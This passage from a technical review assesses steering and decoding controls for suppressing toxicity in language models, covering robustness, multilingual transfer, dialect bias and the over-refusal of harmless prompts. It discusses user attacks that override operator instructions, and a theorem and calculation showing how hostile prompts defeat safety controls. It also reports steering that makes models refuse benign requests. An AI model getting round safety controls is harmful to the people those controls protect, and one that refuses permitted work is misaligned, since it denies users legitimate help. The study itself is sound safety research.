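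The type-token ratio worked here because steering damaged text mainly by making it repetitive. Macocco and colleagues warn that the ratio may miss the subtler damage done by better methods. Reporting it alongside perplexity takes almost no extra effort and would reveal loops that get good perplexity scores.

### Adding a concept is harder than removing one

Much of the evidence about how steering affects fluency comes from adding concepts, which is a harsher test than suppressing rare ones because it requires a larger change to the model's output distribution. If one answer in a thousand to a programming question mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, making every answer mention it requires a KL divergence from the original model of at least −ln(0.001), or 6.9 nats. Removing toxicity from a model that is toxic 3% of the time requires at least −ln(0.97), or 0.03 nats.

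Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared controls on this harder task, using instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and 500 concepts for each layer tested. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

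Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero for any grade makes the whole score zero, so a method can't make up for broken text by mentioning the concept more often. For each concept, the researchers used five instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths, then tested it on five others.

On average, instructions scored 0.89, LoRA 0.62, adding a difference of means (the basic steering algorithm) 0.24, and sparse autoencoder features 0.17. Increasing the strength of any steering method made the model worse at following instructions. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained the concept, with an AUC of 0.94, so its weak steering was not due to a failure to recognise the concept.

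Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think the sparse autoencoder score reflects poorly chosen features. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and with several sets of tags the features came close to LoRA's *AxBench* score, though not to prompting's. But they took the LoRA score from the original experiment, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so some of the improvement probably came from an easier test. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

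### Training the vector

A steering vector trained by gradient methods can work much better than one computed as a difference of means. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, which trains the vector on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training aims to make the answer with the concept more likely than the other when the vector is added, and less likely when the activation's component along the vector is removed.

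An earlier method, BiPO, trains on similar pairs but measures each answer's probability relative to the unsteered model. Its β sets how closely the steered model stays to the original, much like the β in the KL formula. Wu and colleagues argue that this constraint hurts when the original model would almost never give the wanted answer. Their table of injection scores supports this. The Gemma 2 figures below are averages over two layers, and the Gemma 3 figures come from a different test with longer answers.

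| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Vector trained with BiPO | 0.19 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Vector trained to predict answers with the concept | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |

All these models are instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning does not make a model completely resistant to steering. Macocco and colleagues got weak results on such models using vectors and maps calculated from example texts, and a difference of means also does badly here. Most of the improvement comes from training the vector, since RePS does little better than the simpler training objective on the two largest models. In both studies, instructions work better than steering for injection.

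The two studies seem to disagree about removal. Wu and colleagues reversed their trained vectors to suppress concepts that the prompts called for. They scored the answers as in *AxBench*, except that an answer got a high concept grade when the concept was absent. In a second test, the concepts were 20 simple rules about what an answer contains, and the user told the model to ignore the operator's instruction. For Gemma 2, the table gives the earlier layer's score, then the later layer's.

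| Test and control | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary suppression: instruction | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Ordinary suppression: RePS vector | 1.21, 0.93 | 1.10, 0.83 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| User attack: instruction before the user's message | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| User attack: RePS vector | 0.81, 0.56 | 0.95, 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

In ordinary use, the instruction suppressed concepts better than the vector on every model. Under attack, the instruction failed more often as the models grew, probably because larger models are also better at following the user's contrary instruction. The vector did better than the instruction under attack on both Gemma 3 models, but on Gemma 2 only at the earlier layer. The software adds the vector whatever the user writes, so a user can't contradict it the way they can an instruction.

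The prompts from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity resemble an attack more than ordinary use, which may explain why instructions did poorly on them. Macocco and colleagues also used general requests for harmless text, while Wu and colleagues had a language model write a specific instruction for each concept. A steered model that avoids toxicity by writing nonsense would get full marks for removing toxicity under Macocco and colleagues' scoring, but zero on a harmonic mean that includes fluency. Until someone grades the fluency of Macocco and colleagues' detoxified texts, it is unclear how much of steering's lead over instructions would remain under that stricter score.

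## Whether control holds across prompts

A control can lower the average rate of toxic text but fail on the prompts most likely to produce it. Suppose 99% of prompts lead to toxic text 5% of the time and the other 1% do so 90% of the time. A control that cuts the first rate to 0.5% but doesn't affect the second lowers the overall rate by about three-quarters, from 5.9% to 1.4%.

Researchers can look for cases where control fails by testing prompts likely to produce the unwanted text, prompts unlike the examples used to build the control, other languages, and longer texts or conversations. There is fairly good evidence on hostile prompts but little on conversations.

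### Prompts that pull towards the unwanted text

The most detailed experiment concerns sentiment. Liu and colleagues, who developed DExperts, collected 100,000 prompts from web pages. They had GPT-2 Large continue each prompt 25 times and used a classifier to label every continuation positive or negative. They then chose 5,000 neutral prompts with 12 or 13 positive continuations, 2,500 negative prompts with none, and 2,500 positive prompts with at least 24. They steered the model toward both positive and negative sentiment, including on prompts that usually led to the opposite. The table shows how often each method produced the wanted sentiment.

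| Method | Towards positive: neutral prompts | Towards positive: negative prompts | Towards negative: neutral prompts | Towards negative: positive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1% |
| PPLM | 53% | 9% | 61% | 10% |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 61% | 4% | 66% | 6% |
| DAPT | 77% | 14% | 67% | 13% |
| Expert on its own | 80% | 44% | 76% | 38% |
| GeDi | 86% | 27% | 91% | 60% |
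| DExperts, large experts | 94% | 36% | 96% | 64% |

Every method did much worse when the prompt's sentiment opposed the target. With positive text as the target, DExperts fell from 94% to 36%, GeDi from 86% to 27% and PPLM from 53% to 9%.

The drop could be mostly due to negative prompts' lower starting chance of a positive continuation, even if DExperts shifts the odds as much as it does on neutral prompts. On neutral prompts, it turns even odds of a positive continuation into odds of about 17 to 1. If a negative prompt starts with a 3% chance, multiplying its odds by 17 gives 35%, close to the measured 36%. The unsteered model's 0% probably understates the starting chance, because Liu and colleagues chose the negative prompts for having no positive continuations. A prompt with a true chance of 5% would still produce 25 negative continuations in a row 28% of the time. An operator could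 steer harder on negative prompts, but this would further reduce fluency.

The positive expert on its own did best on negative prompts, but its perplexity was 64, compared with 46 for DExperts. Liu and colleagues had trained it on film reviews, and it tended to turn every text towards films. Subtracting only the anti-expert hardly worked, because moving away from negative text doesn't by itself produce positive text.

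Sentiment control is harder than detoxification because the classifier labels every text positive or negative, so a bland continuation may not count as a success. A detoxified model, by contrast, only has to avoid abuse. The anti-expert alone substantially reduced toxicity on non-toxic prompts. The sentiment results show that the prompt matters a great deal, but they probably exaggerate how much it would weaken a toxicity control.

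Liu and colleagues tested toxicity only on non-toxic prompts, so the comparison with toxic prompts comes from Kwak and colleagues. In their tests, DExperts had a toxicity probability of 32% on toxic prompts and 8% on non-toxic ones, while GeDi had 17% and 23%. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both methods average 20%. DExperts is the better choice if nearly all prompts are non-toxic, but GeDi is better if many are toxic and the operator can accept its much higher perplexity.

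A pooled score would hide this difference. *DESTEIN* (2024) tests GPT-2 Large on 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts, chosen after rescoring with the current version of Perspective. Its main table gives one figure per method. DAPT, for example, lowers expected maximum toxicity from 0.557 to 0.378, but that figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each kind of prompt.

The wording of a test can also make its prompts sound harder than they are. Krause and colleagues took the prompts for GeDi's human evaluation from the openings of toxic comments, but kept only those that a classifier could not label with confidence, because they wanted prompts likely to provoke aggression without being openly toxic. Their results therefore cover borderline prompts and provide little evidence about prompts that already contain slurs.

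In Ko and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B, RAD at its highest strength cut expected maximum toxicity by 56% on non-toxic prompts and by 45% on challenging ones. Even so, the steered model was more toxic on the challenging prompts than the unsteered model was on the non-toxic ones.

### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

The DExperts sentiment test also gives some evidence that control carries over to unfamiliar prompts, since experts trained on film reviews worked well on neutral text from the web. The evidence for steering vectors is less encouraging. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined individual prompts as well as averages, and found many prompts for which the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

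They used contrastive activation addition on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question had one answer that showed a behaviour and one that didn't. For each question they measured

m = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. The slope shows how well steering works. If m rises from −1 without steering to 1 at a strength of 1, the slope is 2. A negative slope means that the vector makes the wanted answer less likely.

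On several datasets, nearly half the questions had negative slopes. An average can hide this. For example, if steering raises m by 2 on two-thirds of questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average change is still an increase of 1.

Part of the problem came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had assigned the letters A and B at random so that the vector would not favour one of them. Steering still worked better for some behaviours when the wanted answer was A, and for others when it was B. Similar differences appeared between "Yes" and "No". On many datasets, most of the variation between questions remained unexplained.

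They also tested each vector after adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones too (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but they were less effective on average. They carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both prompts. This is a drawback for a safety control, because an operator needs the vector most when a prompt makes the model behave unusually badly.

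Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 of these datasets. Steering moved about a third of all samples in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% on the most reliable dataset to 50% on the least reliable, which is what steering in a random direction would produce.

The researchers tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly best. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they succeeded and failed on mostly the same datasets.

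A better predictor was how far the training examples agreed with one another. With dᵢ as the activation difference for pair i and v as the steering vector, Braun and colleagues measured agreement as

agreement = average over pairs of cos(dᵢ, v)

Suppose one dataset has the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. Another dataset has the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), which are just as long. Their average is (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the average represents neither difference well. Datasets whose differences were more similar to their average had larger steering effects and fewer samples that moved the wrong way.

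Separation between the two groups of activations also predicted success. To measure it, the researchers projected every activation onto the line through the two group means and computed

d′ = distance between the means / √(average of the two variances)

If the means are at −1 and 1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint, assuming normally distributed activations.

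*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the first author's master's thesis, extends this analysis. It uses the same datasets and model, so it is not an independent replication. But it helps answer a question Tan and colleagues left open, whether some vectors failed because the datasets were too small. For most datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. The 150 pairs were among the 500, which raises the similarity a little, but the vectors still seem to stabilize quickly, so more examples of the same kind would probably not make an unreliable vector reliable.

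None of these datasets measures toxicity. Their multiple-choice questions cover topics such as personality, political and ethical views, and attitudes to being monitored or corrected. The studies count any fall in m as a failure, even if the model still chooses the same answer. Both used chat models, on which simple steering tends to be weaker. A toxicity vector could be more or less reliable than most of the vectors tested.

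Before using a steering vector, an operator can check with little extra computation whether it is likely to work across prompts, because the agreement and d′ calculations need only the activations already recorded to build the vector. If the activation differences for insults, threats and slurs point in different directions, one vector is unlikely to suppress all three. The operator should also report the share of test prompts on which steering raises toxicity, since the usual averages don't show it.

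### Prejudice without abusive words

A sentence can express contempt for a group without an insult or slur, for example by claiming that its members can't be trusted with money. A control built from comments that people labelled as toxic may learn mainly to avoid abusive words, so it could remove the slurs from a prejudiced text without removing the prejudice.

Testing whether control holds across prompts requires a grader that can recognise veiled hostility. Suppose 5% of a model's texts are openly abusive and 5% are prejudiced in polite language, and a classifier catches 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second. It flags 6% of all texts. If a control removes every openly abusive text but none of the politely prejudiced ones, the classifier then flags 1.5%. Measured toxicity falls by 75%, although only half the harmful text has gone.

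*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* reports "perfect safety" for DExperts on explicit toxicity, but this result covers only toxicity that the classifier recognises. The study's ToxiGen test had no unsteered baseline, so it cannot show whether DExperts has any effect on implicit hate.

CausalDetox, which shifts selected attention heads, provides somewhat better evidence. It lowered average toxicity scores by about 30% on two collections of implicit hate, compared with 17% on a collection of openly toxic sentences. This suggests that activation steering can do more than suppress toxic words, though human ratings of steered and unsteered continuations of the implicit prompts would be more convincing than Detoxify's scores.

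### Other languages

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a multilingual counterpart to *RealToxicityPrompts*. They searched more than 100 million web documents and collected 25,000 prompts in each of 17 languages. Like *RealToxicityPrompts*, the collection covers the whole range of Perspective toxicity scores. They found too few toxic documents in nine languages, so they added machine translations, which make up about a sixth of the total. The toxicity scores of originals and translations had a correlation of 0.73, so translation often changed a text's score.

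The study tested 62 models with 5,000 prompts per language, generating ten continuations of up to 512 tokens for each prompt. The table shows average toxicity for three multilingual models, with languages grouped by how much data exists for them.

| Model | High-resource languages | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 7B | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |

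All six multilingual models in the full comparison were most toxic in low-resource languages. The trend is less regular than the paper's summary suggests, since three of the six were less toxic in medium-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Toxicity was highest in Hindi and Czech and lowest in Russian and Dutch. Jain and colleagues suspect that models are trained on little Hindi text and receive little safety training in Hindi.

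Some of these differences may come from the grader, Perspective. Its training data are mostly English, and it uses separate models for German and Portuguese, so the same score may not mean the same thing in two languages. "Low-resource" is also relative here, because all 17 languages have a fair amount of digital text. They are the languages Perspective supports, so this test cannot be run for most of the world's languages.

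Jain and colleagues tested models as released, without attached controls, so their results show where a control is needed but not whether one built in English would work there. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) bears more directly on transfer between languages, although its method changes the model's weights. It reports that training on Indo-European languages detoxified four multilingual models more effectively than training on other languages. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the reported reductions in toxicity were 10.4% for Spanish, 9.3% for German and 2.3% for English.

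The researchers attribute the pattern to shared scripts and to each language's share of the original training data. The amount of training data doesn't easily explain the small reduction for English, which usually has the largest share. Languages that share a script often share vocabulary and grammar too, so the experiment can't show that the script itself matters.

Attached controls probably differ in how well they transfer across languages. A blocklist of English words has no effect on Hindi. An expert and an anti-expert trained on English comments would probably give similar predictions for Hindi text, so their difference would contain little information about toxicity. A steering vector is more likely to transfer if the frozen model represents an insult similarly in both languages. That similarity is uncertain, since activation caps calibrated on English do not transfer reliably to other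 languages.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* concludes that methods effective in English routinely do worse in low-resource languages and in languages with complex word forms. It also warns that a model trained on English speakers' preferences may misjudge what is offensive elsewhere. A control can therefore work in a new language and still enforce the wrong norms. An operator serving several languages needs separate test results for each, using prompts written by native speakers rather than translated from English.

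### Longer texts and conversations

Many toxicity tests stop after 20 tokens, about one sentence, but small risks add up in longer answers. On non-toxic prompts, DExperts with large experts had a 12.8% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25, equivalent to a 0.55% risk per continuation if every prompt were equally risky. A 500-token answer contains 25 stretches of 20 tokens. If each stretch independently carried the same risk, 12.8% of such answers would include something toxic.

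The true figure could be higher or lower. A harmless opening makes a harmless continuation more likely, but one hostile sentence can lead the model to write more of them. Tests on short continuations can't show which effect is stronger.

Some controls also weaken as the text grows. GeDi divides its evidence by the length of the text, so it responds less to a single bad word in a longer text. In the earlier example, "stupid" kept 18% of a neutral word's weight as the 20th token of a neutral text, but it would keep about 85% as the 200th. GeDi's filter may still remove the word, but the reweighting has little effect by then. DExperts applies its full correction however long the text is.

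Prompts in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* average about 400 tokens, compared with 12 in *RealToxicityPrompts*. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced more toxic text on *PolygloToxicityPrompts* than on earlier collections, and Jain and colleagues think the longer prompts are part of the reason. The prompts also came from different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so the model continues from its own earlier polite or abusive text. A conditional control that checks only the first message would miss a conversation that turns hostile later. The toxicity tests of PPLM, GeDi, DExperts, RAD and SASA scored single continuations, so they provide no evidence about control over several turns. A suitable test would fix the user's side of a conversation, run it with and without the control, and report toxicity for each turn.

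### Whether a rare behaviour remains reachable

Hostile prompts reduce control in experiments, and there is a theoretical argument that they always can. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions, if a model retains any probability of a behaviour, however small, there is a prompt that brings it out.

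They treat the model's distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved source P₋ and a well-behaved source P₊:

P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

The weight w is small in a safe model. A prompt s then acts as evidence about which source is writing. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the bad source after s = w / (1 − w) · P₋(s) / P₊(s)

If sentences from the bad source raise the logarithm of these odds by at least d on average, the odds grow roughly as w · exp(dn) after n sentences. They reach 1 to 1 when n = ln(1/w) / d, which is 2.8 sentences for w = 0.000001 and d = 5. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences, because n depends on the logarithm of w.

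The full theorem guarantees a prompt of length

n = [ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / d

that brings the model's average behaviour score within ε of a level that the bad source never exceeds. The scores run from −1 for very bad to 1 for very good.

Wolf and colleagues extend the argument to three common safeguards. A standing instruction to behave well increases the required prompt length in proportion to its own length. Choosing the best of n samples adds only ln(n)/d, or about half a sentence for ten samples at d = 5. In a conversation, the model's own harmless replies count as evidence for the good source, so the user must supply more text in total than in a single prompt.

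The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that the bad source stays bad after every possible prompt and that its sentences remain distinguishable from the good source's however long the text becomes. A small probability of bad behaviour does not guarantee either condition. For example, if a model inserts a swear word into one sentence in a thousand, at random and regardless of context, no prompt can make it swear more often.

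Real models respond to context, so the mixture is a more plausible description of them than random swearing. Wolf and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 13B Chat. They could not extract the model's bad source, so they used a fine-tuned copy as a stand-in. For one personality trait, the chat model's predictions approached those of the copy after about three sentences, which matches the theory. They describe the mixture as one of several ways to model a language model and leave more realistic versions to later work. The theorem also assumes that every sentence has a true behaviour score, but people often disagree about what is toxic. A limit on prompt length could also block some of the prompts that the theorem guarantees exist.

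The researchers deliberately left steering vectors out of the analysis and suggest that control during generation may avoid the problem. That depends on the kind of control. If a control divides the odds of toxic text by a fixed factor, a sufficiently hostile prompt can raise them by the same factor. DExperts achieved a factor of 17 on neutral sentiment prompts, which corresponds to ln 17 = 2.8, so at d = 5 about half a sentence of hostile text would cancel it. If a filter instead rejects every text its classifier flags, no prompt can get a flagged text through, but prompts can still produce toxic text that the classifier fails to recognise.

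The theorem does not establish how often ordinary users would write such a prompt by accident, which matters more for most applications than whether one exists. Some people deliberately try to defeat safety controls, and good results on ordinary prompts are not evidence that a control would withstand their attempts.

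## Legitimate speech lost to suppression

An operator can make a control work on more prompts by increasing its strength or by lowering the toxicity score that triggers it, but both changes also suppress more harmless text. In experiments from 2021, this loss was largest for African American English and for text that mentions minority groups.

### How harmless features come to look toxic

African American English has its own consistent grammar, including double negatives such as "ain't nobody". More than 30 million people speak it, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Crowdworkers who label comments are often unfamiliar with it and mistakenly judge it toxic. Even with perfect labels, the names of minority groups would still be more common in toxic comments than in others, because many abusive comments target these groups.

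Controls that forecast whether a finished text will be toxic, such as FUDGE and GeDi, may steer a language model away from the word "Muslims" before it has written anything about Muslims. Suppose 60% of the training comments that contain the word are abusive, compared with 10% of all comments. Given only that word, the control's attribute model should predict a 60% chance of toxicity. That prediction is right for those comments but far too high when the language model is continuing an encyclopedia article.

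Raising the control strength α multiplies the error. Suppose that after "My brother is", the toxic anti-expert in DExperts gives "gay" ten times the probability that the non-toxic expert does. The control then cuts the word's weight relative to a neutral word tenfold at α = 1 and a hundredfold at α = 2.

Perspective over-flags reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate speech, while missing much of the hate aimed at marginalised groups. Hartmann and colleagues note that in Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Welbl and colleagues found that 27.9% of tweets in African American English scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in mainstream American English. The two sets of tweets differed in content, so some of that gap may reflect real differences in toxicity.

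### Two studies from 2021

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested four methods on GPT-2 Medium: further training on clean text (DAPT), PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten continuations. They measured how well the model predicted three sets of non-toxic tweets under each method except the filter, which acts only on finished text. The first set was in mainstream English, the second contained equivalents of those tweets in African American English, and the third mentioned identities such as "gay" or "Muslim".

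PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the mainstream tweets and 4.3 on the identity tweets. Without control, perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on their mainstream equivalents. As the researchers increased GeDi's control strength ω, this ratio climbed to almost 400. The paired tweets have the same meaning, so a difference in topic can't explain the gap.

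A few tokens can dominate perplexity, so a ratio of 400 does not mean that the text is 400 times worse. In a 20-token tweet, dividing one token's probability by ten billion roughly triples the perplexity, even if the other 19 tokens are unaffected.

The human evaluation is easier to interpret. Xu and colleagues used the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts. For each prompt, three crowdworkers compared a 30-token continuation from a detoxified model with one from plain GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity, but all except DAPT made the text less fluent. Quality fell further on the African American English prompts, especially in how well the text kept to the topic. Raters preferred GeDi's continuation on this measure only half as often for these prompts as for mainstream ones.

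Part of the overall loss probably came from training the controls on online comments but testing them on tweets. Vocabulary may explain some of the difference between dialects, since at least one of the African American English prompts contained a reclaimed slur.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in versions of their 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on filtered web text. They measured loss per token on Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The original model had almost the same loss for female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for female actors. The original model also had a lower loss for Hispanic Americans than for European Americans (3.46 and 3.68), but filtering raised it most for Hispanic Americans. Detoxification can therefore introduce a bias that the original model did not have.

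On tweets, the original model already had a higher loss for African American English (5.53) than for mainstream English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Perspective also rated the filtered model's continuations as toxic more often when the prompt was in African American English, although human raters found similar toxicity for both dialects.

Those models were retrained, but Welbl and colleagues also calculated the effect of filtering a frozen model's output. If a text scores above the threshold, their filter accepts it with a probability of 10⁻⁸, which adds at most 18.4 nats to the loss for the whole text. Multiplying the increase in loss per token by the average sentence length and dividing by 18.4 gives the share of sentences the filter would reject. The last column assumes an average of 25 tokens per sentence.

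| Sentences about | Increase in loss per token | Estimated share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 0.21 | 29% |
| Asian Americans | 0.21 | 29% |
| African Americans | 0.24 | 33% |
| Male actors | 0.27 | 37% |
| Female actors | 0.30 | 41% |
| Hispanic Americans | 0.30 | 41% |

These figures are for a very strict threshold of 0.01, which the researchers used in their toxicity tests. At 0.05, the estimates fall to between 3% and 7%, and the highest is for African Americans. Differences in sentence length could explain some of the variation between groups.

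### Dialect bias in newer models

Newer studies show that dialect bias persists in current models, though they test it without a toxicity control. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) examined 17 reward models, which score answers for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. They translated 1,843 test items into African American English with rules that native speakers had checked. On the translated items, the reward models agreed with the preferred answers less often, by an average of four percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

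The errors can also weaken protection. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one reward model scored the refusal above the answer that disclosed the PIN. It reversed that ranking when the question and answers were in African American English.

Whether reward models penalise African American English itself is less clear. All 17 models scored mainstream text higher than its machine translation into the dialect, but on 2,365 pairs written by people, only six scored mainstream English higher and nine scored African American English higher. Unnatural wording may explain some of the bias against the translations. Still, RAD adds a reward model's score to the logits at every step, so any such bias would directly affect the generated text.

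*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The researchers countered this preference with a steering vector, the average difference between activations for matched sentences in African American and mainstream English. The vector improved dialect matching about twice as much as the best alternative they tried, with little loss of fluency in mainstream English.

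That experiment also suggests how a toxicity vector could suppress a dialect. Let D be the average activation for African American English minus the average for mainstream English. Suppose 30% of the toxic examples and 10% of the non-toxic ones are in African American English. The non-toxic mean minus the toxic mean then contains (0.10 − 0.30) · D, or −0.2D. Adding this vector at a strength of 1 moves every activation towards mainstream English by a fifth of the distance between the two dialect averages, whether the text is toxic or not.

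An operator could estimate D from matched sentences and remove the part of the toxicity vector v that lies along it:

v′ = v − (v · d) d, where d = D / ‖D‖

This may also weaken the control if some of the toxicity signal lies in the same direction. Neither study tested the correction.

### Refusal of harmless requests

A steered base model may drift to another topic without the reader noticing, while a chat assistant usually fails more visibly, by refusing. For example, someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer process may get a warning about violence.

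XSTest measures this with 250 harmless prompts that sound sensitive and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the unsafe prompts but fail every harmless one. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses GPT-4o to identify refusals, because a keyword search can miss a refusal worded as a polite explanation that redirects the user. By this measure, a model fine-tuned to give a fixed refusal to unsafe requests refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones. Because that model was retrained, its results provide a comparison for methods that keep the model frozen.

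A steering vector that is always on can cause the same problem. *PatchBench* (2026) describes building a refusal vector from harmless prompts, each paired once with a refusal and once with compliance. Adding the vector to the middle half of the layers produced high refusal rates on harmful prompts but noticeably worse results on benign ones. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions made models reject prompts they otherwise accepted. Refusals increased most in Llama models and least in Gemma models.

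*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares two ways of responding when a detector flags a prompt. One steers the activations towards refusal, and the other returns a fixed message. The table shows the share of harmless prompts refused on XSTest and the more difficult OR-Bench-hard.

| Version | XSTest | OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|
| No added control | 2.0% | 32.5% |
| Detector and fixed refusal | 2.0% | 47.5% |
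| Detector and steering | 2.0% | 46.3% |

Steering and the fixed refusal message reduced successful attacks equally, so steering had little advantage. The detector wrongly flagged 21% of the OR-Bench-hard prompts. If those false alarms were unrelated to the model's own refusals, a fixed refusal would raise the refusal rate from 32.5% to 46.7%, close to the measured result. Almost all the added refusals therefore come from the detector. The researchers identified refusals by their wording, so they may have missed some polite ones.

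If XSTest had been the only test, neither control would have appeared to suppress any legitimate speech. Operators need a harder test, preferably built from their own users' requests.

### Better labels and causal estimates

The most direct remedy is to correct the labels. Annotators who know a dialect, or who at least know that a comment is written in it, should make fewer mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend better annotation but did not test it. They trained their controls on data from a Jigsaw competition about reducing unintended bias, so using data collected with such bias in mind was not enough to prevent it.

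Better labels also can't remove the link between certain groups' names and toxicity, because abusers target those groups. Counterfactual pairs address this with sentences that differ only in the group named. A dataset could include both "Muslims are kind" and "Swedes are kind" as non-toxic, and both "Muslims are stupid" and "Swedes are stupid" as toxic. If every sentence appears with every name and with the same label, the name no longer helps predict the label. But some labels should change with the name, because a claim that invokes an old stereotype about one group may be harmless when made about another.

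Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, use counterfactual sentences to estimate how much each word contributes to toxicity. They mask a word, let another language model suggest replacements, and measure how the classifier's score f changes:

effect of word t = average over sentences s containing t of [f(s) − average f(s′)]

Here s′ is the sentence with t replaced. In their example, a sentence calling people of one gender stupid scores 0.92. Replacing the word for the gender lowers the score to an average of 0.88, an effect of 0.04, while replacing "stupid" lowers it to an average of 0.05, an effect of 0.87. Averaged over many sentences, the largest effect on any of three classifiers was 0.11 for "women", 0.07 for "Muslim" and 0.05 for "Black".

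CFL scores a text by the sum or the maximum of its words' effects, then fine-tunes the language model to lower that score. This changes the model's weights, but an operator could instead use the table of effects to adjust a frozen model's logits. CFL cut the toxicity probability of the language model OPT from 23.7% to 12.0% on non-toxic prompts but left it at 96.6% on toxic ones.

Madhavan and colleagues also report a smaller rise in loss on text about protected groups than Welbl and colleagues found for their filtered models. The smaller rise is weak evidence that their method is less biased, because a control that barely changes the response to toxic prompts should also raise loss less on other text. A fair comparison would test the methods at the same reduction in toxicity.

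The estimates also depend on the classifier. If it scores "I am a gay man" too high because of the word "gay", replacing that word with "tall" lowers the score, and CFL counts the whole drop as the effect of "gay". If the replacements are other group names that trigger the same error, the bias cancels out. Bias against dialect is harder to correct this way because dialect involves grammar as well as single words.

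### Conditional control

Another remedy is to steer only when necessary. *AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no detector with a learned matrix that computes the shift from the activation, and constrains that shift to be close to zero for harmless activations. For example, if harmless activations were (5, 0) and (2, 0), a matrix that used only the second number would leave both unchanged but still shift (2, 4).

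*Steering to Say No* (2026) applies calibrated refusal steering to models that process images and text. It reports that steered models had consistently low refusal rates for questions within the permitted subject, while models instructed to adopt a restricted persona often refused such questions.

Conditional control reduces the total amount of legitimate speech lost, but it can still suppress some dialects more than others. With Perspective as the detector and a threshold of 0.5, the control would have activated for 27.9% of the African American English tweets and 15.4% of the mainstream ones. AlphaSteer has a similar weakness, because its constraint covers only activations like those in its harmless examples. If these examples contain little African American English, the constraint may not protect that dialect from steering.

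### Services for children

Some over-suppression can be reasonable. Welbl and colleagues stress that safety criteria depend on the application and the audience. Suppose a text has probability p of being inappropriate. Let M be the cost of letting an inappropriate text through and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)B, or

p > B / (B + M)

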